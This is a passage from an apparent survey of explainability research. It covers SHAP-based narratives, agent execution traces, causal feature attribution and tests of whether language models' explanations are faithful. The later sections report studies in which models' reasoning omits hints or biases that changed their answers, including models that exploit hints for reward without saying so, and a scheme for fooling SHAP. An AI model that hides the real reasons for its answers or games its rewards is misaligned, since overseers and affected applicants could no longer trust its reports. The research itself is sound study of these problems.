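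The simpler system's success calls for some caution, because the same kind of extraction both guides the rewriting and measures the result. If the extraction misses an error, the writer gets no instruction to fix it, and the story counts as correct. He and Martens examined the flagged stories by hand but did not look for missed errors, partly because the earlier test on 60 faulty stories had found none.

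The system also does not address assumptions. One football story that passed the check attributes the effect of a team's fouls to poor discipline, which may have disrupted its play and "created an unfavorable impression". The rewriting made the ranks clearer but did not establish whether discipline or impressions affected the prediction.

### Narratives about what an AI agent did

Some narratives can draw on a better record than a table of averages. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a search engine. Its software can log each action and result in an *execution trace*. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn these logs into explanations for ordinary users.

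The method first divides the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, a language model proposes yes-or-no answers on whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled and whether the log contains evidence that it is. Evidence can come from the agent's own notes and inputs or from the results of its tools. Every "yes" must cite a specific log entry, and a program rejects proposals without valid support. Another language model then writes the narrative from the resulting report.

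Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room that costs less than 150 euros and allows free cancellation. The agent finds a room for 140 euros and books it, but nothing in the log mentions cancellation. The report would mark the price as supported and record a mismatch for cancellation, because the agent acted as if that requirement was settled when the log had no evidence for it. The report would also record a mismatch if the log showed that a requirement was settled but the agent carried on as if it were not.

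Vineis and colleagues tested the method on two sets of agent tasks and three types of agent. Both human and language-model raters judged its narratives more faithful and more complete than those from a language model that received only the log and a request to explain it.

A trace supports some claims that a SHAP table can't. If the narrative includes the claim that the agent found the price and then booked the room, a reader can confirm both events and their order in the trace. But the trace can't confirm that the agent booked the room *because* of the price, since it might have booked the first room it found at any price. To test that, a researcher would have to change the price in the search result and run the agent again. Vineis and colleagues claim only to make the recorded process easier to inspect, not to show that the agent's answer was correct.

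### When the table is wrong

The audits of SHAP narratives all treat the table of SHAP values as correct. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues and He and Martens state this assumption. Without it, a narrative's agreement with the table is not evidence that the narrative is faithful to the model.

The experiment with reversed scores shows how much an audit depends on the table it uses. Suppose a language model had copied a reversed table exactly and written that a team's goals lowered its chances. An audit against the table in the prompt would have given that story 100%. A story that gave goals their original effect would have lost marks, and the rewriting system would have changed it to match the reversed table.

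## Studies of whether feature scores show causes in the model or in the world

A table of SHAP scores can misdescribe a model even when nobody has tampered with it. To find the expected output when only some of an applicant's features are known, SHAP fills in the rest with values from other applicants, runs the model on the results and averages the outputs. Researchers disagree about which other applicants to use. *Conditional* scores use only those who match the applicant on the known features. *Interventional* scores, which some papers call marginal, use everyone.

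### A score for a feature the model ignores

The choice matters when features are correlated. In the earlier bank example, half the applicants are under 25 and rent, the other half are older and own their homes, and the model uses only age. If it outputs 1 (high risk) for applicants under 25 and 0 for everyone else, the average output is ½. For a 22-year-old who rents, the scores for age and housing must add up to ½, the difference between her output of 1 and the average.

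To compute conditional scores when housing comes first, SHAP averages the model's output over the renters. They are all under 25, so the expected output rises from ½ to 1 and housing gets a score of ½. If age comes first, age gets the ½ and housing gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of ¼.

To compute interventional scores when housing comes first, SHAP fixes housing at "rents" and draws ages from all the applicants. Half of them are under 25, so the expected output stays at ½ and renting contributes 0. Renting also contributes 0 when age comes first, so age gets the full ½.

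A letter based on the conditional scores could therefore say that renting raised the applicant's risk. The letter would pass an audit against the table, even though changing her housing would never change the model's output.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an equivalent example to argue that interventional scores are the right ones for explaining a model. They distinguish a program's inputs from the facts those inputs record. Typing "owns" into the housing field does not change the age field, however closely age and housing are related in real life. A researcher can therefore study how the inputs affect the output without knowing how applicants' real circumstances affect one another. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with interventional ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing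 and colleagues think the approximation was the correct method and that researchers who tried to bring it closer to the conditional average were making it worse.

Interventional scores still need careful reading. In a linear model, which adds up weighted features, each feature's score is

score = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

A feature that the model doesn't use always scores zero, but a score of zero doesn't show that a feature is unused. For example, an applicant who asks for exactly the average loan amount gets a score of zero for loan amount, even if that feature has the largest weight in the model.

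Checking that the scores add up doesn't help to choose between the two versions. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call an explanation method consistent if inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. They show that SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores add up to the output. But ¼ + ¼ and ½ + 0 both add up to ½, so consistency doesn't show whether renting should get a nonzero score.

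### True to the model or true to the data

Critics of interventional scores object that mixing values from different people creates applicants who could not exist. At this bank, SHAP would run the model on 22-year-old homeowners, although the records contain none. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) accept that both versions have a drawback and argue that the choice between them should depend on the purpose.

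In one study, researchers trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional scores still gave it credit. Crediting it would be an error in an account of how the model works, but it could help an investigator who suspects a model of using permitted features as a stand-in for a forbidden one.

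Two further tests by Chen and colleagues favoured different scores. In the first, they ranked each loan applicant's features by score and reset them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear in the quantity they measured and the interventional score equals the change from resetting a feature to its average. In the second, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of those 40. The trained model used a few genes from each correlated group, and conditional scores also gave credit to correlated genes that the model did not use, some of which were true causes.

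Conditional scores produced a better list of genes to test in a laboratory, but they don't measure causes, since they also give credit to neighbours that have no effect. A refused applicant can't run such tests, so interventional scores are the better choice for a letter explaining why the model refused her.

### Scores that use a causal graph

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third version, which takes account of how the features affect one another in the world. When it sets a feature to a value, everything that the feature causes changes as well. Suppose that at this bank being young causes people to rent, and compare the model that uses only age with one that uses only housing. The scores for the 22-year-old renter are:

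| Version | Model uses only age | Model uses only housing |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Age ½, renting 0 | Age 0, renting ½ |
| Conditional | Age ¼, renting ¼ | Age ¼, renting ¼ |
| Causal | Age ½, renting 0 | Age ¼, renting ¼ |

The conditional scores are the same for both models, so a narrative based on them can't show which feature the model uses. The causal scores differ between the models, but they give age some credit even in the model that doesn't use it, because being young leads people to rent and renting raises the output. This credit is reasonable in an account of how a person comes to be rated high risk, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether correcting a wrong age on the form would change the output.

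Heskes and colleagues tried their method on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October 2012 and 6,241 for a day in December, both at about 13 degrees. Interventional scores explained the two predictions in almost the same way, by the temperature. Causal scores also attributed part of each prediction to the season, so the two explanations differed, since 13 degrees is cool for October but warm for December. Heskes and colleagues argue that this is closer to how people assign causes, but they leave confirmation to later user studies. To compute the causal scores, they had to specify that the season affects the weather. The causal order is obvious in this case but would be harder to settle for income, debt and employment.

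The terminology is still confusing. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) works only with the interventional version, while *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses "plain SHAP" for the conditional one and notes that other papers use "plain" for the interventional one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes such scores name the version. The same advice applies to narratives, since a prompt that explains only "SHAP scores" doesn't give the language model enough information to interpret a score for renting.

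### Disagreement and manipulation

Other methods besides SHAP also score features. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for inputs near the one being explained, and gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each feature. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

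Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement in several ways. The simplest was the share of top features that two methods have in common. If one method's top three are balance, loan length and age, and another's are balance, housing and job, the agreement is 1/3. If the bank switched methods, two of the three causes named in its letter would change. In tests with six methods on four datasets, the explanations often disagreed. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

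Later researchers tried to explain the disagreement and to remove it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reproduced it on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and examined how the scores depend on the baseline and on how researchers prepare the data. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement part of training, so that developers can choose how far a model's explanations should agree. This would help a bank avoid sending conflicting letters, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

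Two methods can also disagree without either having failed. The interventional and conditional scores for the 22-year-old disagree about renting, but each correctly measures a different thing. Restating either score as "renting raised your risk" is a problem because readers can't tell which of the two was measured.

Developers can also exploit these methods to make an unfair model look fair, as Dylan Slack and others showed for LIME and SHAP in earlier work cited by Krishna and colleagues. The impossible applicants suggest how this could work. Suppose a bank builds a model that uses ethnicity when a row of data looks like a real person and income when it doesn't. If most of the rows that SHAP creates look unreal, ethnicity will get a small score, and a narrative that is faithful to the scores will help hide the discrimination.

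*Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis*, by Robeer, Bex and colleagues, goes beyond feature scores by mapping which features influence a model's output and which only accompany it. The model predicts emotions in Reddit comments. In the graph, one kind of arrow marks a feature that affects the prediction, as the presence of an emoji might, and another marks a feature that shares a hidden cause with the prediction. The graph also marks links whose direction can't be determined from the data. Robeer and colleagues infer the arrows from observed comments and predictions, so the arrows still need testing, for instance by adding an emoji to a comment and running the model again.

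### A good predictor can be bad advice

Feature scores can be right about a model, and a test on the model can confirm them, without showing what causes the outcome in the world. For example, a model that predicts salaries may give a higher figure to people who rent a penthouse, because people with high salaries can afford one. Renting the penthouse is an effect of the salary, so moving into one will not bring a pay rise.

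*CAS* (2026) writes the two questions as two quantities. SHAP and LIME explain

f(x) − f_base

which is the gap between the model's prediction for a person and a reference prediction. Someone who wants advice needs

E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x]

which is the average difference in the real outcome Y, for people like this one, between taking an action (a₁) and not taking it (a₀). For the penthouse, the first quantity is large and the second is about zero. Estimating the second requires assumptions about the world. For example, people with and without penthouses must be comparable once we allow for the recorded facts about them, and there must be some of each among similar people.

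Buijsman discusses a more dangerous case in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, which Rich Caruana and colleagues had reported in 2015. A model predicted a lower risk of death for hospital patients with pneumonia if they also had asthma. The hospital had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved lives. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" was true of the model, but a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma might have sent home the patients who most needed care.

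The effect of acting on a stand-in depends on whether the model's output determines the decision. An employer sets the salary, so the penthouse does not raise it. But a bank may use its model to decide on loans, so an applicant who changes a feature the model uses can get a loan without becoming more likely to repay it.

### How explanations change beliefs about the world

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested whether people confuse the two kinds of claim. In two experiments with 364 people in total, participants advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine features:

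- An advanced degree and the sector he works in, which plausibly affect pay.
- Hours of sleep, a smart watch and an office plant.
- Expensive haircuts, expensive clothes, several skiing trips a year and a penthouse, which are more likely to result from high pay.

The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group also read a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had rented a penthouse. For each feature, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, how confident they were, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary.

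Participants who read the explanations recommended the features more strongly than either other group (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The prediction alone did not significantly change the recommendations. It did raise people's expectations of how well the features predict salary, but adding the explanations did not raise them significantly further. So the explanations seem to have changed what people thought would work without changing how well they thought the features predict salary. The exceptions were the degree and the sector, which people already recommended strongly without any explanation.

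The effect was fairly small, so Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and gave half of them a warning. In the version for people who read explanations, they wrote that AI systems learn correlations, that a feature correlated with a higher salary need not cause one, and that the explanations were about these correlations. Explanations again led to stronger recommendations among people who were not warned. Recommendations from people who read both the explanations and the warning were significantly weaker (p = 0.01) and no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

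The warning therefore removed the measurable extra effect of the explanations, but people's beliefs may not have returned to normal. In this experiment, the prediction alone had also made recommendations stronger than in the control group (p = 0.02). Participants saw the warning again before answering the questions, a reminder that a bank's letter would not provide. The warning also lowered recommendations for almost all the features. A general warning can make people more cautious, but it doesn't identify which features might help, such as a degree, and which won't, such as a penthouse.

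The explanations described what the AI system would have predicted, without telling a story or using "because" or "as a result". A researcher can verify such claims by changing an input. (This system was fictional, so there was nothing to verify.) Even a fully verified claim about a model can therefore leave readers with a false belief about the world. It is reasonable to expect a causal narrative to do so at least as often, but Tešić and Hahn did not test one.

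### Building the explanation on a causal model

A more ambitious remedy is to work out what would happen in the world if the person acted. *Algorithmic recourse* means explaining a decision in terms of what a person can change to get a different one. Suppose a bank writes to an applicant advising her to raise her income, and she takes a better-paid job. Her time with her current employer drops to zero, and the model might refuse her again for that reason. A test that changed only the income field would miss this. Good advice requires a causal model of the applicant's life as well as access to the bank's model.

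Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, explain classifiers that judge photographs of celebrities' faces. They intervene on concepts such as grey hair, which people understand more easily than pixels. A causal graph determines which other concepts should change too, an image generator alters the photograph to match, and the classifier judges the new version.

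Among people whom one classifier had rated young, adding grey hair changed the rating to old in 31.8% of cases, and adding glasses did so in 0.2%. Grey hair changed the rating much more often for men (58.0%) than for women (18.1%). The causal graph affected the results when one concept influenced others. In the graph for an attractiveness classifier, makeup can make a nose look more pointed. With this graph, adding makeup changed the rating of young women from unattractive to attractive with a probability of 41.0%, compared with 35.3% when makeup was assumed to affect no other concept.

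These figures depend on the causal graph being right, and a language model chose the direction of many of its arrows. One arrow runs from gender to smiling, which Bjøru and colleagues admit may not be a true causal process. They also assume that the generator changes only what they ask it to, although its pictures of grey hair were poor, which may have affected the ratings. For makeup, they calculated that any causal model with this graph that fits the data would give a figure between 40.1% and 44.2%. The narrow range is reassuring, but it assumes that the graph is right, and they note that there is no automatic way to verify a causal model.

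Other researchers use a causal graph to attribute the real outcome, rather than the model's prediction, to features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) compares the expected outcome under interventions on different sets of features, using a graph learned from data. The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features give more than a million. More computing power helps to calculate them all, but it doesn't help to check whether the graph is correct.

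### Can a predictive model still explain the world?

Buijsman argues that machine learning can produce causal explanations of the world, and that the clearest cases come from systems built for the purpose. They start from a causal graph and then estimate the size of each effect. Suppose we want to know how much a training course T raises a salary y, when background facts X, such as education, affect both:

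y = θT + g(X) + E₁
T = m(X) + E₂

Here θ is the effect of the course, and E₁ and E₂ are whatever the background facts leave unexplained. One model uses X to predict who takes the course, and another uses X to predict salaries. The researcher then checks whether people who were more likely to take the course than predicted from their background also earned more than predicted. An ordinary predictive model has no counterpart to the second equation, so it can attribute to the course a difference that education caused.

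Buijsman describes an oil-spill study that used this method and found that chemical dispersants slowed the natural breakdown of oil in water with little salt but sped it up in saltier water. The method needs a causal graph first, though, and learning one from data is unreliable. In one test he describes, a system drew a true arrow correctly in 54 of 100 runs and backwards in 35.

He is more cautious about ordinary predictive models. Researchers have begun to extract small sets of equations from large networks. These equations describe how the output depends on a few meaningful variables. If the variables stand for things in the world, such as carbon dioxide and sea ice, the equations can be read as a *candidate* explanation of the world. This gives some hope that a narrative about an accurate model can teach us about the phenomenon it predicts.

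But Buijsman expects most candidate equations to be wrong as they stand. Those extracted from the pneumonia model would still show asthma lowering the risk of death, and those from some climate models would violate conservation of energy. Adding the missing variable, such as the level of care, might reduce the problem, but a predictive model still does not represent how its inputs affect one another. He therefore treats the extracted equations as a starting point for experiments. In the pneumonia case, these would test whether asthma protects patients even when they receive the same care as everyone else.

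## Tests that change the input and check a language model's account of itself

Researchers can test a language model's explanation of its own answer even though there is no table of scores to check it against. They change one element of the question, then check whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions that element.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the language model Qwen2.5-72B has to judge whether a man is outdoors. The text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the model assigns 99.8% probability to "can't tell". When "the building" becomes "the greyish building", it assigns 93.8% to "yes", with the explanation that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. But the man was sweeping the ground in the first version too, so that can't be what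 changed the answer.

### Four outcomes and one score

Each test of this kind has one of four outcomes:

| | Explanation gives the element as a reason | Explanation leaves the element out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | Faithful on this point | Unfaithful: a real cause is missing |
| Answer stayed the same | Unfaithful: the cause appears to be false | Faithful on this point |

A cause missing from the model's explanation is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than a stated cause that appears false. When changing a stated cause leaves the answer the same, that cause may still have produced the original answer, because a second cause can take over from it, as with the backup gene.

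Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced a version of this test in 2023 that looked only at the top row. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, noticed a loophole: a model that repeats the whole question as its explanation never leaves out a cause, so it gets a perfect score without telling anyone which words mattered. They proposed measuring whether explanations mention influential words *more often* than other words. Their later and simpler version is Phi-CCT, the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word:

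Phi-CCT = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a and b count the cases where the answer changed, with and without a mention, and c and d count the cases where it stayed the same, with and without a mention. Suppose a researcher inserts one word into each of 100 loan applications and gets these counts:

| | Mentioned | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | a = 30 | b = 20 |
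| Decision stayed the same | c = 10 | d = 40 |

The score is (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) ÷ √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) = 1,000 ÷ 2,449, or about 0.41. A score of 1 means that explanations mention the inserted word exactly when it changed the decision. A score of 0 means that mentioning the word is unrelated to whether it changed the decision, as with a model that repeats everything.

The score also depends on how often insertions change the model's decision. In the example, explanations mention 60% of influential words and 20% of the others. If those rates stay the same but only 20 insertions in 1,000 change the decision, the score falls to 0.14, even though the explanations are no worse. This problem is realistic, since on one dataset only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore added a second measure that does not depend on how rare influential words are. Across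 75 models, those that were better at the tasks were also more faithful on every measure. But the tasks tested common sense, where the sensible reason for an answer is usually also the real one, so the trend may not hold when a model's real reason is one people would object to.

Most randomly inserted adjectives and adverbs make a sentence odd, so Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate the results and kept only the most natural 5%. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, raise the related objection that removing a comma can be enough to change a language model's answer. "Greyish" may therefore have changed the answer by disturbing the sentence rather than through its meaning. A researcher could test this by inserting other irrelevant words in the same place. If most of them changed the answer too, the true explanation would be that the answer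 was unstable, and explanations based on sweeping or on the colour of the building would both be unfaithful.

### Hints about the answer

A hint changes answers far more often than a random adjective does. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased prompts towards one answer, for example by adding a suggestion from a supposed expert. This shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning traces did not mention the biasing features. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In another experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, but their traces mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

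Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, which also summarises these earlier results, applied the method to 12 models with downloadable weights. They included DeepSeek-R1 again and some models released as recently as early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. The table covers the five hints that consisted of added text, and gives the share of influenced cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint, according to two methods of judging:

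| Hint | Influenced cases | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose B in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes it is B" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A hidden tag lists B as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grader expects B" | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| "A leaked answer key has B" | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
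| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The models scored between 39.7% and 89.9% when judged by Claude Sonnet 4, and size did not predict the score well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the score rose partly because the new hints were more explicit and the judge's criterion was broader, so the two figures don't show that the model improved.

The choice of judge matters most for the professor hint. The keyword method accepted any trace containing a phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. Nearly every trace apparently referred to the professor, but only about half presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The stricter standard is the right one for a causal narrative, because a letter can mention an applicant's age without saying that age led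 to the refusal.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the change. Young's sixth hint allows a rough estimate of how common such chance switches are. It only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs. Chance switches probably don't explain much of the overall result. But if they were equally common with the "earlier conversation" hint, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases. Traces would be unlikely to cite a hint that had no effect, so the 35.5% figure may be too low.

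Users often see only the final answer, not the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted answer. Such words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed hints in 819 cases, and none of its answers contained a hint word. The search probably overstates how often traces acknowledge hints, because its list included common words such as "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in a trace thousands of words long. The low figures for answers are harder to attribute to the search method. A refused applicant who received only the answer would usually learn nothing about the hint.

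### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests don't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so a reasoning trace might leave out the hint for the same reason that an account of a forest fire leaves out oxygen. They tested this by having models answer the same question many times. They reasoned that if a trace omits the hint only because it can't include everything, some of the other traces should mention it.

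With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor was close to 90%. Sampling more traces made little difference in the smaller models for two hints that involved no person: a hidden tag and a pattern of black squares marking the answer. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many traces that omit the professor are incomplete. They also swapped the reasoning text and found that a trace can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint.

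The distinction is fair, but the 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 independent traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but someone who read a single trace would still miss the hint about 87% of the time. The comparison with oxygen also fails in these cases, because the test showed that the answer would be different without the hint. A reader who sees only arguments from the subject matter will wrongly expect the same answer without the professor.

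### Influences that researchers did not plant

Researchers write hints in order to mislead, so a model could fail these tests and still explain ordinary decisions well. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unmentioned influences on loan, hiring and university admission decisions. Their search is automatic:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests concepts that might affect the decision, such as religion or writing style.
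2. For each concept, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the concept and one that removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. A statistical test compares how often the concept turned a rejection into an approval with how often it did the reverse.
5. The search discards any concept that the reasoning cites as a reason in more than 30% of the changed decisions.

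In a test with 2,500 synthetic loan applications, a sentence saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, or about 93 applicants. The model mentioned religion in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it justified the rejection by saying the applicant's debt was too high for their income, and the approval by saying the same debt was acceptable because the applicant was creditworthy. Each explanation makes sense on its own, and only comparing them shows that the debt did not determine the decision.

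In the hiring task, the unmentioned effects of gender favoured women, and those of race favoured applicants whose names or details suggested that they were Black. These effects were between 2.7 and 5.1 points. One model also favoured candidates who spoke better Spanish. Across all three tasks, the 95% confidence interval included zero for about a third of the detected effects, so some of them may not be real.

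Comparing changes in both directions largely accounts for random variation, because chance should produce about as many new approvals as new rejections. But this works only across the whole set of applications and can't show that religion decided any particular case. The edits may also change more than the applicant's religion. A sentence about attending a temple may suggest ties to the community, which would break Woodward's condition that an intervention must affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model remove concepts whose edits changed something else as well, but some odd combinations remained, including a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia.

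### Comparing every concept in a question

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test all the concepts in a question and compare the whole pattern of influence with the whole pattern of mentions. They have GPT-4o list the concepts and then rewrite the question with one of them replaced or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times, so that one unusual run can't decide the result. The causal effect of concept C in question x is

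CE = average over new values c′ of D(answers when C = c′ ‖ answers to x)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the change makes no difference. The second quantity, the explanation-implied effect (EE), is the share of explanations that present the concept as having influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two across its concepts.

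In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to say which of them is generally incompetent, or that it can't tell.

| Concept | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: share of explanations | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: share of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
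| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% | 0.04 | 2% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0% | 0.28 | 2% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, though this hardly affected its answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which had the largest effect. The plain correlation between each detail's effect on the answers and how often the explanations cited it is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical method also draws on the other questions. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 because the men's actions did affect its answers, but its explanations almost never mentioned wealth either.

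Matton and colleagues found three kinds of missing or misleading cause:

- **Safety measures.** GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. With the information about wealth removed, the actions were just as ambiguous, but it often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages answers about social groups. The test verifies that the information about wealth changed the answer, but not that safety training was the reason.
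- **Social bias.** GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent when he was the rich one. Its explanations did not mention wealth as a reason.
- **Medical evidence.** In a question about a young woman with signs of an eating disorder, the fact that she was alert when she reached hospital had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32). Its explanations never cited this fact. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.10 or less.

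Across 30 questions about social groups, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. All three scored lower on 30 medical questions, between 0.30 and 0.50. The samples are too small to rank the models, since GPT-4o's score on the social questions could plausibly lie between 0.24 and 0.86. The method also works less well when two concepts carry the same information. If an application shows low income in two places, changing only one may not change the decision, just as fixing only the balance did not change it for the applicant who also had a short employment record.

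### Predicting the model from its explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from what explanations are useful for. A faithful explanation, they argue, should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer sees the answer and has to predict the model's judgement of a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is called normalised simulatability gain:

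NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, so the gain is 30%. Perfect prediction gives a gain of 100%, and a negative gain means that explanations made predictions worse.

Five language models acted as observers and predicted the behavior of 18 models, including ones from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment and moral dilemmas. Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy of 4 to 11 percentage points.

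An explanation might help only because it is sensible, regardless of which model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. This is some evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that language models lack access to the processes behind their answers and so are unlikely to report on them directly. But the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from another family, almost nine-tenths as much. Nisbett and Wilson similarly found that people's explanations of their own behaviour resembled strangers' guesses.

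Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

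Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for using artificial edits. When they applied the method of Matton and colleagues to records of breast cancer patients, it produced medically inconsistent cases. They instead used pairs of real cases that differ in at most two features. This keeps every case realistic but limits what the test can detect. If every applicant under 25 rents and nobody else does, as in the earlier bank example, only an artificial applicant can show that an explanation wrongly names renting as the cause.

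They also argue that hint tests are becoming uninformative because newer models rarely switch to the hinted answer. That may be true of the strongest models, but the 12 models Young tested still switched in 20% to 45% of runs on average.

### How both kinds of test can be right

An explanation can pass a prediction test and fail a mention test. Suppose an observer has to predict a model's decisions on 100 variations of a loan application. The account balance determines 96 of the decisions, and a sentence about religion determines the other four. An explanation that cites only the balance lets the observer predict 96 decisions correctly. A mention test covers only the four decisions that religion changed, and the explanation fails on all four because it omits religion. An observer who relied on the explanation would know how the model usually decides but could miss that it discriminates.

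The two kinds of test also use different material. Hint experiments select cases in which a questionable influence changed the model's answer, while Mayne and colleagues used mostly ordinary features, such as blood pressure, that a model can easily cite. As this difference would predict, their average gain was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. In the income task, however, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex and race made little difference, so bias was not the main source of error.

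The prediction test is more relevant to an applicant who wants to know which change would probably get the loan. A regulator looking for discrimination needs the mention test, because an influence that affects 4% of decisions hardly alters an average but may still be illegal.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

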